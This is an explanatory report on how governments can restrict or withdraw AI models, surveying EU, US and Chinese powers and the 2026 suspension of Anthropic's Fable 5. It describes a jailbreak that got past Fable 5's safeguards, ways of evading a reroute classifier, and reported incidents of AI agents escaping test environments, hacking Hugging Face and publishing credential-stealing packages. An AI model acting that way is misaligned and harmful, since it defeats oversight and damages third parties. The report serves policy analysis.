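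Utah's pilot lasts one year, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026). This gives the state a backstop, because the permission lapses unless the state renews it. Utah has meanwhile added pilots for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). It is too early to say whether any of these pilots will reveal errors, or whether Utah would act on them.

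### A geofence that the maker can remove

DJI, a Chinese company, makes most of the consumer drones that Americans fly. From 2013 its software kept the drones away from major airports. In January 2015 one of them crashed on the White House lawn, and within days DJI announced an update to block flights over central Washington.

A DJI drone compared its satellite position with a stored list of zones. Its motors would not start inside a locked zone, and it stopped in the air if it reached the edge of one. Pilots with permission to fly there could ask DJI to unlock the zone. American law did not require DJI to do any of this.

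On 13 January 2025 DJI replaced its locked zones in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss. It argued that pilots are responsible for their own flights, that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had never required the locks, and that waiting for an unlock had delayed emergency crews. These are fair points, but Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected that the locks mattered most for pilots who don't know the rules. The change also came at an awkward time, four days after a drone damaged a firefighting plane over Los Angeles.

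The FAA could not make DJI keep a safeguard that the agency had never required. A federal rule still requires most drones to broadcast their identity and position, which helps police find a pilot afterwards but doesn't stop the drone. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, this rule provides oversight, whereas the safeguard that DJI dropped was a control.

For ten years the locks had cost the government nothing and had probably prevented many careless flights, which may be why nobody hurried to write them into law. Anthropic's ownership rule for Chinese companies is similarly a company policy, which Anthropic could drop by changing its terms.

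### How users undid Selective Availability

Selective Availability was the US military's way of giving everyone GPS while keeping the best accuracy for itself. A GPS receiver works out its distance from each satellite by timing a radio signal. The military added small errors to the satellites' clocks and to the positions they broadcast. A clock error of 100 billionths of a second shifts the measured distance by 30 metres. Authorised receivers could subtract the errors. *GPS and the Limits of Control* (Porteous and Kaplan, 2026) gives the accuracy as 101.2 metres for the civilian service and 16.4 metres for the military one.

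Civilians soon found that they could as well. Leaving out smaller sources of error, a receiver measures

d = r + e

where r is the true distance to the satellite and e is the deliberate error. A station at a precisely surveyed place already knows r, so it can calculate e = d − r and broadcast the result by radio. Because e is nearly the same for all receivers in the neighbourhood, each of them can subtract it. Nobody needs the military's key. Surveyors went further and used the radio wave itself to reach an accuracy of centimetres.

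In 1995 the FAA awarded a $475 million contract for a national correction system that would remove errors the Pentagon was adding to civilian GPS signals. The armed forces had bought tens of thousands of civilian receivers by 1994, so the policy also made some of their own equipment less accurate. A 1994 forecast put the GPS market for the following decade at $42 billion with the restriction and $64 billion without it.

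President Clinton ended Selective Availability in May 2000. By then the military had learned to jam GPS within a limited area, so it could deny the signal to an enemy without degrading it for everyone else. Porteous and Kaplan therefore regard the policy as a useful interim measure. That seems right, although the corrections had made the policy ineffective against skilled users well before it ended.

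The military also encrypted its more precise signal, and this separate restriction held up much better because receivers without the key could not use the signal properly. Selective Availability gave users a good signal with an error they could remove.

Porteous and Kaplan compare Selective Availability with Anthropic's practice of sending some risky questions to a less capable model. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a user who gets the weaker model's answer cannot subtract an error from it to recover the stronger model's answer. The user has to disguise the question so that it never triggers the switch. An open-weight model with safeguards is the closer match, because the user already has the full ability, restricted only by a removable layer.

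### What made control hold

| Case | Permission needed in advance | Known operator | Physical location | Data for the authority | Did control hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California robotaxis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though Cruise's was incomplete | Yes, but repairs often failed |
| Baidu in Wuhan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some, unpublished | Yes |
| Utah prescriptions | Yes | Yes | Partly, through the patient | Yes | Too early to tell |
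| DJI's locked zones | No | The maker, but often not the pilot | Yes | No | Until DJI removed them |
| Degraded civilian GPS | No | No | No | No | Only against unskilled users |
| Encrypted GPS | Yes, a key | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Six cases are too few to show which condition matters most, but advance permission was present in every case where control worked. Location mattered less, since control over DJI's drones failed even though they always tracked their position, while control of encrypted GPS worked worldwide. Permission helps because a company that needs it to operate has to keep the authority satisfied. The DMV could keep Waymo off the freeways until the company showed that its next software update worked, without having to prove in court that the update would fail.

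Regulators needed the companies' data, but it was unreliable. Cruise's account left out the dragging, and Waymo's school bus update did not end the violations. In both cases the regulator did better once it had another source. Other sources are fairly easy to find for robotaxis, because road workers can see a car in a closed lane and school buses in Austin carry cameras. They are harder to find for chatbots, because bystanders cannot see one helping a gang to defraud a pensioner.

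A hosted general-purpose model usually meets only one of the four conditions, a known operator. In most countries its provider doesn't need a licence before release or have to send the authorities regular records of use. A legislature could require both, and could make a voluntary geofence compulsory. But it can't give the model a physical location, since the same copy may answer users in fifty countries within a second. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, even the operator may be unknown.

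A general-purpose model also has no fixed use. The DMV can forbid freeways and leave other roads open, and Utah can list the creams that an AI may prescribe, but nobody can write a similar list for a model that drafts letters, finds software flaws and runs a call centre. An authority can still license particular uses, such as prescribing or sorting emergency calls, and most of the four conditions hold for those uses. The ambulance service in country B would apply for such a licence, but the fraud gangs in country A would not.

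## Which authorities can already order a general-purpose model restricted or withdrawn?

The EU, the United States and China can each already force a general-purpose model out of use. The EU has a power written for this purpose but has not yet used it. The US government relies on export-control law, which was developed for weapons and machinery. China makes companies register public AI services before launch, so its regulators can refuse permission as well as withdraw it.

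### Article 93 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A model, such as GPT-4o, is essentially a set of weights, and a system, such as ChatGPT, is a product built around a model. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research group LawAI, explains that lawmakers first wrote the Act for systems and added the rules on models after ChatGPT appeared.

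The European Commission enforces the model rules through its AI Office. Under the official text, the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may ask a provider "where necessary and appropriate" to:

- meet the duties that apply to every general-purpose model, such as keeping technical documentation;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one at EU level;
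- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

A systemic risk is a danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, for example through cyberattacks or a loss of human control. Article 93 of the EU AI Act requires an evaluation only before the Commission asks a provider to reduce such a risk. Read literally, it lets the Commission ask for a recall without an evaluation. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires public measures to be proportionate.

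The European Commission can collect its own evidence about a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. Evaluators can ask for access to the model's weights, source code and host servers, with as much access as the provider's own employees have. They can also make the provider switch off logging that would show what they are testing.

Before it requests a measure, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which is in effect a negotiation. Suppose the fraud gangs have spread across the EU and the Commission treats the updated model as a systemic risk. The provider might offer to roll back the update for all European customers until it has tested a fix. The Commission could make that promise legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph,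 2026) compares this with EU competition cases, where companies can settle without a formal finding that they broke the law. The Commission can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks its promise or gave misleading information, or if the risk changes significantly.

A settlement of this kind could be fast, since both sides want to avoid a long case. But it covers only systemic risks at EU level, so telephone fraud in a single country might not qualify.

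### How a fine backs a "request"

A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with an Article 93 request risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. The calculation uses turnover from the previous financial year, which favours fast-growing companies.

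Before fining a provider for refusing to comply, the Commission has to send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The model may stay on the market in the meantime, because the fine itself doesn't remove it.

A provider that earns €40 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU, could be fined at most €1.2 billion for refusing a request to restrict or withdraw a model. That is as much as it earns in the EU in 55 days. Refusing might look cheaper if the request threatened all its EU sales for much longer than that, but in practice most customers would move to another of the provider's models, so it would lose far less by complying. A continued refusal could also bring a second case. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments too, which grow for as long as a company refuses, but it sets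 no rate for them.

Under the procedural regulation, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case for a fine. It may do so only if the Act appears to have been breached and the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The regulation sets no time limit on such an order and no separate fine for ignoring it. A provider might also challenge the power itself, because the Act provides for requests, while the power to issue orders comes from a regulation about procedure.

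### Enforcement since August 2026

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. The European Commission had said that the AI Office would continue to rely first on informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers where the dialogues were not enough.

The Commission began using these powers three weeks later. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received one. On 11 September, after several incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen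 (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

In October the Commission disclosed requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office was not satisfied with the documents the companies had volunteered. By late November the Commission was asking for more information, including the number of incidents and where they had affected the EU, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Three campaign groups, supported by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, urged EU leaders to follow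 these questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. By early December the Commission had not announced an Article 93 request or a fine.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers the incidents that prompted this discussion. It applies to models that a company has placed on the EU market, and LawAI points out that an internal OpenAI model, never meant for release, caused most of the damage at Hugging Face. A publicly released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved, which gives the Commission a firmer basis for asking questions. But ordering the internal model withdrawn would achieve little, because customers cannot use it anyway. The Commission would instead have to ask the company to change how it tests models, and the company could argue that the law does not cover that.

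Providers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents, which would help the Commission act early. The Act's definition includes deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property, but probably not a cyberattack that damages only software. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind companies or courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack but not an incident in May, when its agents flooded a public software repository with hundreds of packages, some designed to steal passwords and other credentials.

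The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That is enough staff to investigate a few companies but probably not to evaluate every important new model.

### Orders against AI systems

The AI Act has a separate procedure for products built on models. The European Commission's *Article 79* lets a national regulator evaluate any AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the regulator must give the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company fails to do so, the regulator can ban or restrict the product on its national market and must notify the Commission and the other member states. The ban or restriction counts as justified if nobody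 objects within three months, or within 30 days for a practice that the Act prohibits.

Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, without waiting for an order. High-risk systems include those that sort emergency calls, like the one the ambulance service in country B uses.

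This duty does not apply yet. The 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems:

| Provision | Applies from | Did the amendments change the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 20, for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Article 20, for high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Yes |
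| Article 79 | 2 August 2026 | No |
| Articles 93 and 101 | 2 August 2026 | No |

Article 79 is therefore in force, but regulators can issue an order under it only if a rule has been broken, and few rules apply until December 2027. They can already enforce the transparency rules and the bans on certain practices, which since 2 December 2026 have included generating sexual images of real people without their consent. Even after 2027, the high-risk rules won't apply to a system already on the market until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. If the ambulance service is a public body, its call-sorting software could therefore be exempt from these rules for more than three years.

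The amendments also gave the AI Office exclusive authority over most systems whose provider developed the underlying model, and over systems that form part of a very large online platform. ChatGPT therefore falls under the AI Office. In France, a national regulator would deal with the physiotherapist's appointment app, because its maker built it on another company's model. In cases involving systems, the AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income, which put steadier pressure on the company than a single fine.

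National regulators have been slow to prepare. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which office would serve as their contact point, although the deadline was August 2025.

### Data protection orders

Privacy regulators can act faster if the problem involves personal data. The GDPR lets them limit or ban a company's processing of that data, temporarily or permanently. A chatbot processes its users' data with almost every request, so a ban on processing can in effect ban the service, as it did when Italy blocked ChatGPT. A company that ignores an order risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge these orders in court.

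On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, gave the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot 20 days to say what data they collected, where they stored it and what they had used for training. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, which left the regulator little reason to wait for the deadline. On 30 January it called their answer completely insufficient, ordered them to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy, and opened an investigation.

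The order also shows the limits of this method. OpenAI had cooperated in 2023, but a company that denies being subject to the law and has no office in the EU is much harder to fine. The order did not affect DeepSeek's open weights either, because an Italian business that runs them on its own machines sends no data to DeepSeek.

It is also harder for Italy to act alone against a company with a European headquarters. The regulator in the headquarters country takes the lead, and regulators in other countries can adopt urgent measures for no more than three months. DeepSeek had no European headquarters, so Italy could act first.

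### US export controls

The US Commerce Department can require a licence before certain goods, software or technology leave the country. Copying model weights to a server in Frankfurt sends them abroad just as posting a disk would. In January 2025 the department issued a rule that required licences for exporting the weights of the most capable closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations. In May it announced that it would rescind the rule. Export controls generally do not cover technology that anyone can obtain, so they do not apply to weights already published for download.

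An export can also take place inside the United States. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law treats this as an export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". An Indian engineer in San Francisco on a work visa could need a licence to handle a controlled model's weights. An Indian colleague with a US green card would not, because the law does not count permanent US residents as foreign.

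Export controls apply less clearly to the use of a hosted model, because the user receives the model's answers but not its weights. Older guidance from the department treated providing computing power over the internet as a service, which is not in itself an export. The June 2026 order nevertheless restricted foreign nationals' use of two Claude models. Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, and warns that such a rule also covers indirect access. A foreign employee might, for example, use Claude through a sales platform or coding tool that calls the model in the background.

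The department can impose a licence requirement on one company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement applies once the company has been informed. The letter names the product and the destinations or users, and cites an unacceptable risk that the product will end up in, for example, a weapons programme or a foreign military. The product doesn't have to be on the published control list, and the department doesn't have to consult the public first. The company must then stop the exports or apply for a licence, which the department may refuse.

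Letters of this kind stopped Nvidia and AMD from freely selling their best AI chips to China in 2022. Another in April 2025 covered the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, and the company said it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. Breaking the rules can lead to civil fines of twice the value of the transaction and, for wilful violations, up to 20 years in prison. Those penalties make a company likely to comply with a letter before contesting it.

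Export controls concern foreigners, which leaves a gap for a regulator worried about harm at home. If the members of the fraud gang were American citizens calling from Ohio, a licence requirement would not affect their access.

The newest US rule applies to the chips that run models. Advanced AI chips have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 if they are used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese labs had been renting Nvidia chips abroad without importing any. Because the licence covers the chips, the Commerce Department does not have to decide whether renting out computing time is an export. However, the rule depends on data centre owners identifying their customers.

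The rule could indirectly make withdrawals more useful. According to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. Open-weight models would then lag further behind and take longer to match a withdrawn model.

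### China

China's main chatbot rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, took effect in August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before releasing the service to the public. In practice this covers most general chatbots. Under a 2024 technical standard, human assessors check the answers to at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% must be acceptable. Much of the test concerns political content, so a pass is only partial evidence of safety as the term is used elsewhere.

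A provider that finds users breaking the law must warn them, restrict what they can do, or suspend or end their access. If the provider breaks the rules, the regulator can order it to correct the problem and, if it refuses or the case is serious, to suspend the service. Separate laws on cybersecurity and data provide for fines. The regulator can also have network companies block a foreign service that breaks the rules. In February 2023, before the measures existed, regulators told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer access to ChatGPT, Nikkei Asia reported.

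Registration requires a company to get permission in advance, which was the condition that mattered most with robotaxis. But the rules do not apply to models that the company uses only internally or offers only to users abroad.

Draft export controls that China's commerce ministry published on 16 October 2026 would partly fill that gap. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface. So if the maker of the physiotherapist's app switched to a restricted Chinese model, it could call the model on servers in China without a licence, but hosting a copy in France would require one.

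The Chinese draft protects the technology itself and leaves companies free to sell its output. The American order of June did almost the opposite, restricting foreigners' use wherever the servers were. The Chinese draft also exempts technology that is already public and would give new open-source exports a simpler licence. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), from the newsletter ChinaTalk, explains.

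### The powers compared

| Power | Trigger | Use by early December 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 93 request | "Necessary and appropriate"; an evaluation for systemic risks | None announced | Internal models; the fine comes only after a refusal |
| EU, interim order | Urgent risk and an apparent breach | None announced | Untested in court |
| EU, Article 79 | A risky system that breaks the Act | None found | Most high-risk rules start in December 2027 or later |
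| EU, data protection order | Unlawful use of personal data | ChatGPT in 2023, DeepSeek in 2025 | Dangers that do not involve personal data; downloaded weights |
| US, export-control letter | Risk from a foreign user or use | Chips since 2022, two Claude models in 2026 | US citizens at home; published weights |
| US, November 2026 chip rule | Significant computing power for Chinese companies | In force for about two weeks | Models that are already public |
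| China, service rules | Launch without registration, or a later breach | Routine registration | Internal use and services offered only abroad |
| China, draft export controls | Deploying a restricted model abroad | Advance registration only | Remote use; technology already public |

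## What happened when the US government cut off two Claude models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that no foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Within five hours Anthropic had switched off both models for everybody, including Americans. Fable 5, which had been on the market for less than four days, stayed off for more than 18 days.

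Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations, which used it to find and fix software flaws.

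### From launch to return

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order for voluntary government testing of advanced models before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary about a way past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern time | The Commerce Department's letter reaches Anthropic |
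| 12 June, about 10 pm | Both models are offline |
| 15–16 June | Anthropic's engineers meet officials in Washington, and the talks stall |
| 26 June | Commerce lets a list of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported on the evening of 18 June that both models were still offline. Four members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department the same day about the model's "continued unavailability" (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Some websites wrongly say that the models returned on 18 June.

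Anthropic complied in less than five hours, much less time than OpenAI needed to roll back GPT-4o, but it only had to stop a service and didn't have to keep one running. It also had a strong reason to hurry, because the government's letter took effect immediately and included a threat of criminal and civil penalties.

Restoring access was slower because it depended on negotiations, and it happened in stages. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies were the first to regain Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Foreign organisations that had used it had to wait longer. Fable 5 returned first on Anthropic's own services, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow.

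### A rule for foreigners that stopped everyone

The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reposted Bloomberg report. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff.

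Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, which is plausible. Blocking people abroad would have been easier than identifying foreigners inside the United States. Suppose Anthropic had kept 10 million accounts open because their network addresses and bank cards were American, and 3% of these belonged to foreigners without permanent residence. Anthropic would have been illegally serving 300,000 people, and nothing in their accounts would have shown that they were foreign. Checking passports for all 10 million accounts would have taken ten days at a million checks a day, and every company with an app built on Claude would have had to check its own users as well.

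The rule also applied to people who could have helped repair the fault. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that controls on the model could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix what worried the government. Commerce addressed this on 26 June with a second letter, which allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again and the listed organisations to give access to their own foreign staff.

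In effect, Commerce had replaced a nationality restriction with a list of approved customers. A provider can enforce such a list because it knows which organisation holds each account. For Mythos 5, a list might have been possible from the start, since about 200 firms already had access to Mythos models through Anthropic's programme for defenders. But officials had come to distrust Anthropic's list. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organisations and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China.

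Fable 5 had no such list because anyone could sign up. The narrower option for that model was to restrict one function by blocking the kind of request that had got through. Anthropic eventually did this, but the two sides disagree about whether it had refused to before the order.

### Two accounts of 12 June

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and runs Claude on its cloud. While testing Fable 5, its researchers found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else, and that officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

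The accounts of the next day conflict, and nearly all of them come from people with an interest in the outcome.

| Question | Government side | Anthropic's side | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much warning did Anthropic get? | Officials spent hours early on Friday asking it to withdraw the model | A call at 1 pm gave it 90 minutes and no details | Unnamed on both sides |
| Did it refuse to fix the fault? | Yes | No | David Sacks, a White House adviser, by name; an unnamed source for the company |
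| Was its chief executive available? | Officials heard that he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives replied within 15 minutes | Unnamed on both sides |
| Had anyone misused the jailbreak? | The government suspected a group linked to China | The White House never raised this with the company | Unnamed sources; a company spokesperson |

A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The official was criticizing the company's response to the warning more than the model. Sacks made a similar case under his own name, saying the administration acted reluctantly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic's critics doubted the company's good faith and its defenders doubted the government's,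 partly because the two were already in court over a Pentagon contract.

Officials gave at least three reasons for the order. The letter cited possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, but did not explain how the models would help. Sacks and others pointed to the jailbreak. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

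The reason for the order determines when it should end. If the concern was a jailbreak, Anthropic could fix it. If it was weak security on government computers, the fix was outside Anthropic's control. If it was foreign spies, a better classifier might not be enough, because a spy can also benefit from a model's ordinary abilities.

### What the jailbreak showed

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, for one of them, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit it. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

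These are the company's own tests, but they have some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions an ordinary defender would ask, and that the government's response was out of line with what they had found. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also described the abilities in the report as well short of the cutting edge. But officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. If that were true, Anthropic's comparison would not address the officials' concern.

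Even if both sides accepted the test results, they could disagree about what one jailbreak proves. Anthropic deliberately sets Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which leaves a margin around the dangerous ones. It believes Amazon's technique only got requests in that margin past the classifiers. An official might reply that a technique that works once could be the first step towards abilities that other models don't have. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that testers, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of those abilities, but that somebody will probably find one eventually.

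The answer also determines what the suspension could achieve. If the danger was what Amazon had demonstrated, stopping Fable 5 achieved almost nothing, because people could get the same help from Kimi K2.7 or GPT-5.5. If the danger was the abilities that the safeguards restricted, a suspension could achieve more. AISI's later tests suggest that open-weight models took about five months to match Mythos 5, and the suspension lasted only 18 days.

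Anthropic's broadest objection was that the government's standard, if applied to every company, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That would be true if a single narrow jailbreak were enough to take a model off the market, since no company can yet build a model that resists every jailbreak. But Sacks described a different standard that other companies could meet, under which the government takes a model off the market if the company refuses to fix a known fault. Commerce had published neither standard, so outsiders could not tell which it was applying.

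Some commentators thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the security researcher Peter Girnus says that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition will eventually find a government that agrees. Such advertising helps explain why officials were alarmed, but it doesn't show that Amazon's finding was serious.

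### The terms of return

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in the Amazon report, and says that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Users are notified when a request is blocked, and the request goes to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. The classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic gave no figure for these.

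A 99% block rate can still let a persistent attacker through. If exactly 1% of attempts succeeded and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. In practice, the attempts would not be independent, and a hundred blocked requests from one account should attract attention. Anthropic adds that the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported.

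The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to tell officials about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to provide computing power for government research. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick recorded a commitment to report malicious activity. He also reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Fable 5 therefore returned under conditions that had no stated end date.

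It is hard to tell how much the new classifier mattered to the decision. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which the order had treated as inadequate. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments and said the letter had not needed approval from other departments.

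The four members of Congress had asked in June for the evaluations behind the order. They also asked what Anthropic had to do to have it lifted, who would decide, and whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard. They requested a reply by 26 June. Commerce partly lifted the order that day, citing "significant progress" and appropriate safeguards, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had met the department's concerns.

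Italy's privacy regulator handled this better in 2023, when it published its decision on ChatGPT and set a deadline for the measures it expected. Other companies could read what had satisfied it. An American developer can learn from Anthropic's case to answer officials quickly, but not how good its safeguards have to be. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government lacks both a standard way to evaluate such risks and proportionate remedies for them.

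### A scale for jailbreaks

In early July Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS, runs from 0 (for information only) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores go into it:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
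|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | The answers speed up even expert attackers |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The user needs skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt is enough |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

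The sum gives a provisional level. Reviewers can raise it, for instance if no repair is expected soon, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model reveal the flaw then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. A jailbreak can therefore become less severe as other tools improve, even if the model stays the same.

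Amazon's jailbreak would be a CJS-0 if, as Anthropic's evidence suggests, it added no capability, but it would belong near the top of the scale if, as officials claimed, it opened the full abilities of Mythos 5. The scale would not have settled the dispute in June, but it would have narrowed it to how much capability the jailbreak added. A neutral laboratory could test that by giving several models the same tasks. It would have to be independent of the developer, which has a reason to score jailbreaks of its own models low.

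The draft is also more useful to companies than to governments so far. Anthropic says it will start containing the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms them, but the scale doesn't set a level at which an authority should order a suspension.

Anthropic also opened a channel for anyone to report a suspected hacking jailbreak in Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* calls it markedly more open than usual, because researchers do not have to sign a secrecy agreement and may warn other companies about the same technique. But Anthropic does not pay for reports, and the channel does not cover jailbreaks related to biological or chemical weapons.

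### What customers and other companies lost

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to "hundreds of millions of people". Most of them could switch to Opus 4.8 or another Claude model that the order didn't affect. Few can have built much on a model less than four days old, so the same order would have done far more damage six months later.

Businesses whose software automatically adopts the newest model were more exposed, because they may have been relying on Fable 5 without choosing it. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to look for such connections, reroute or disable them, and record when access stopped and which model took over. It also warned that an outside supplier might keep sending requests to a suspended model unless the customer stepped in. Switching to Opus 4.8 was not always simple, because some companies have to validate a new model before they use it.

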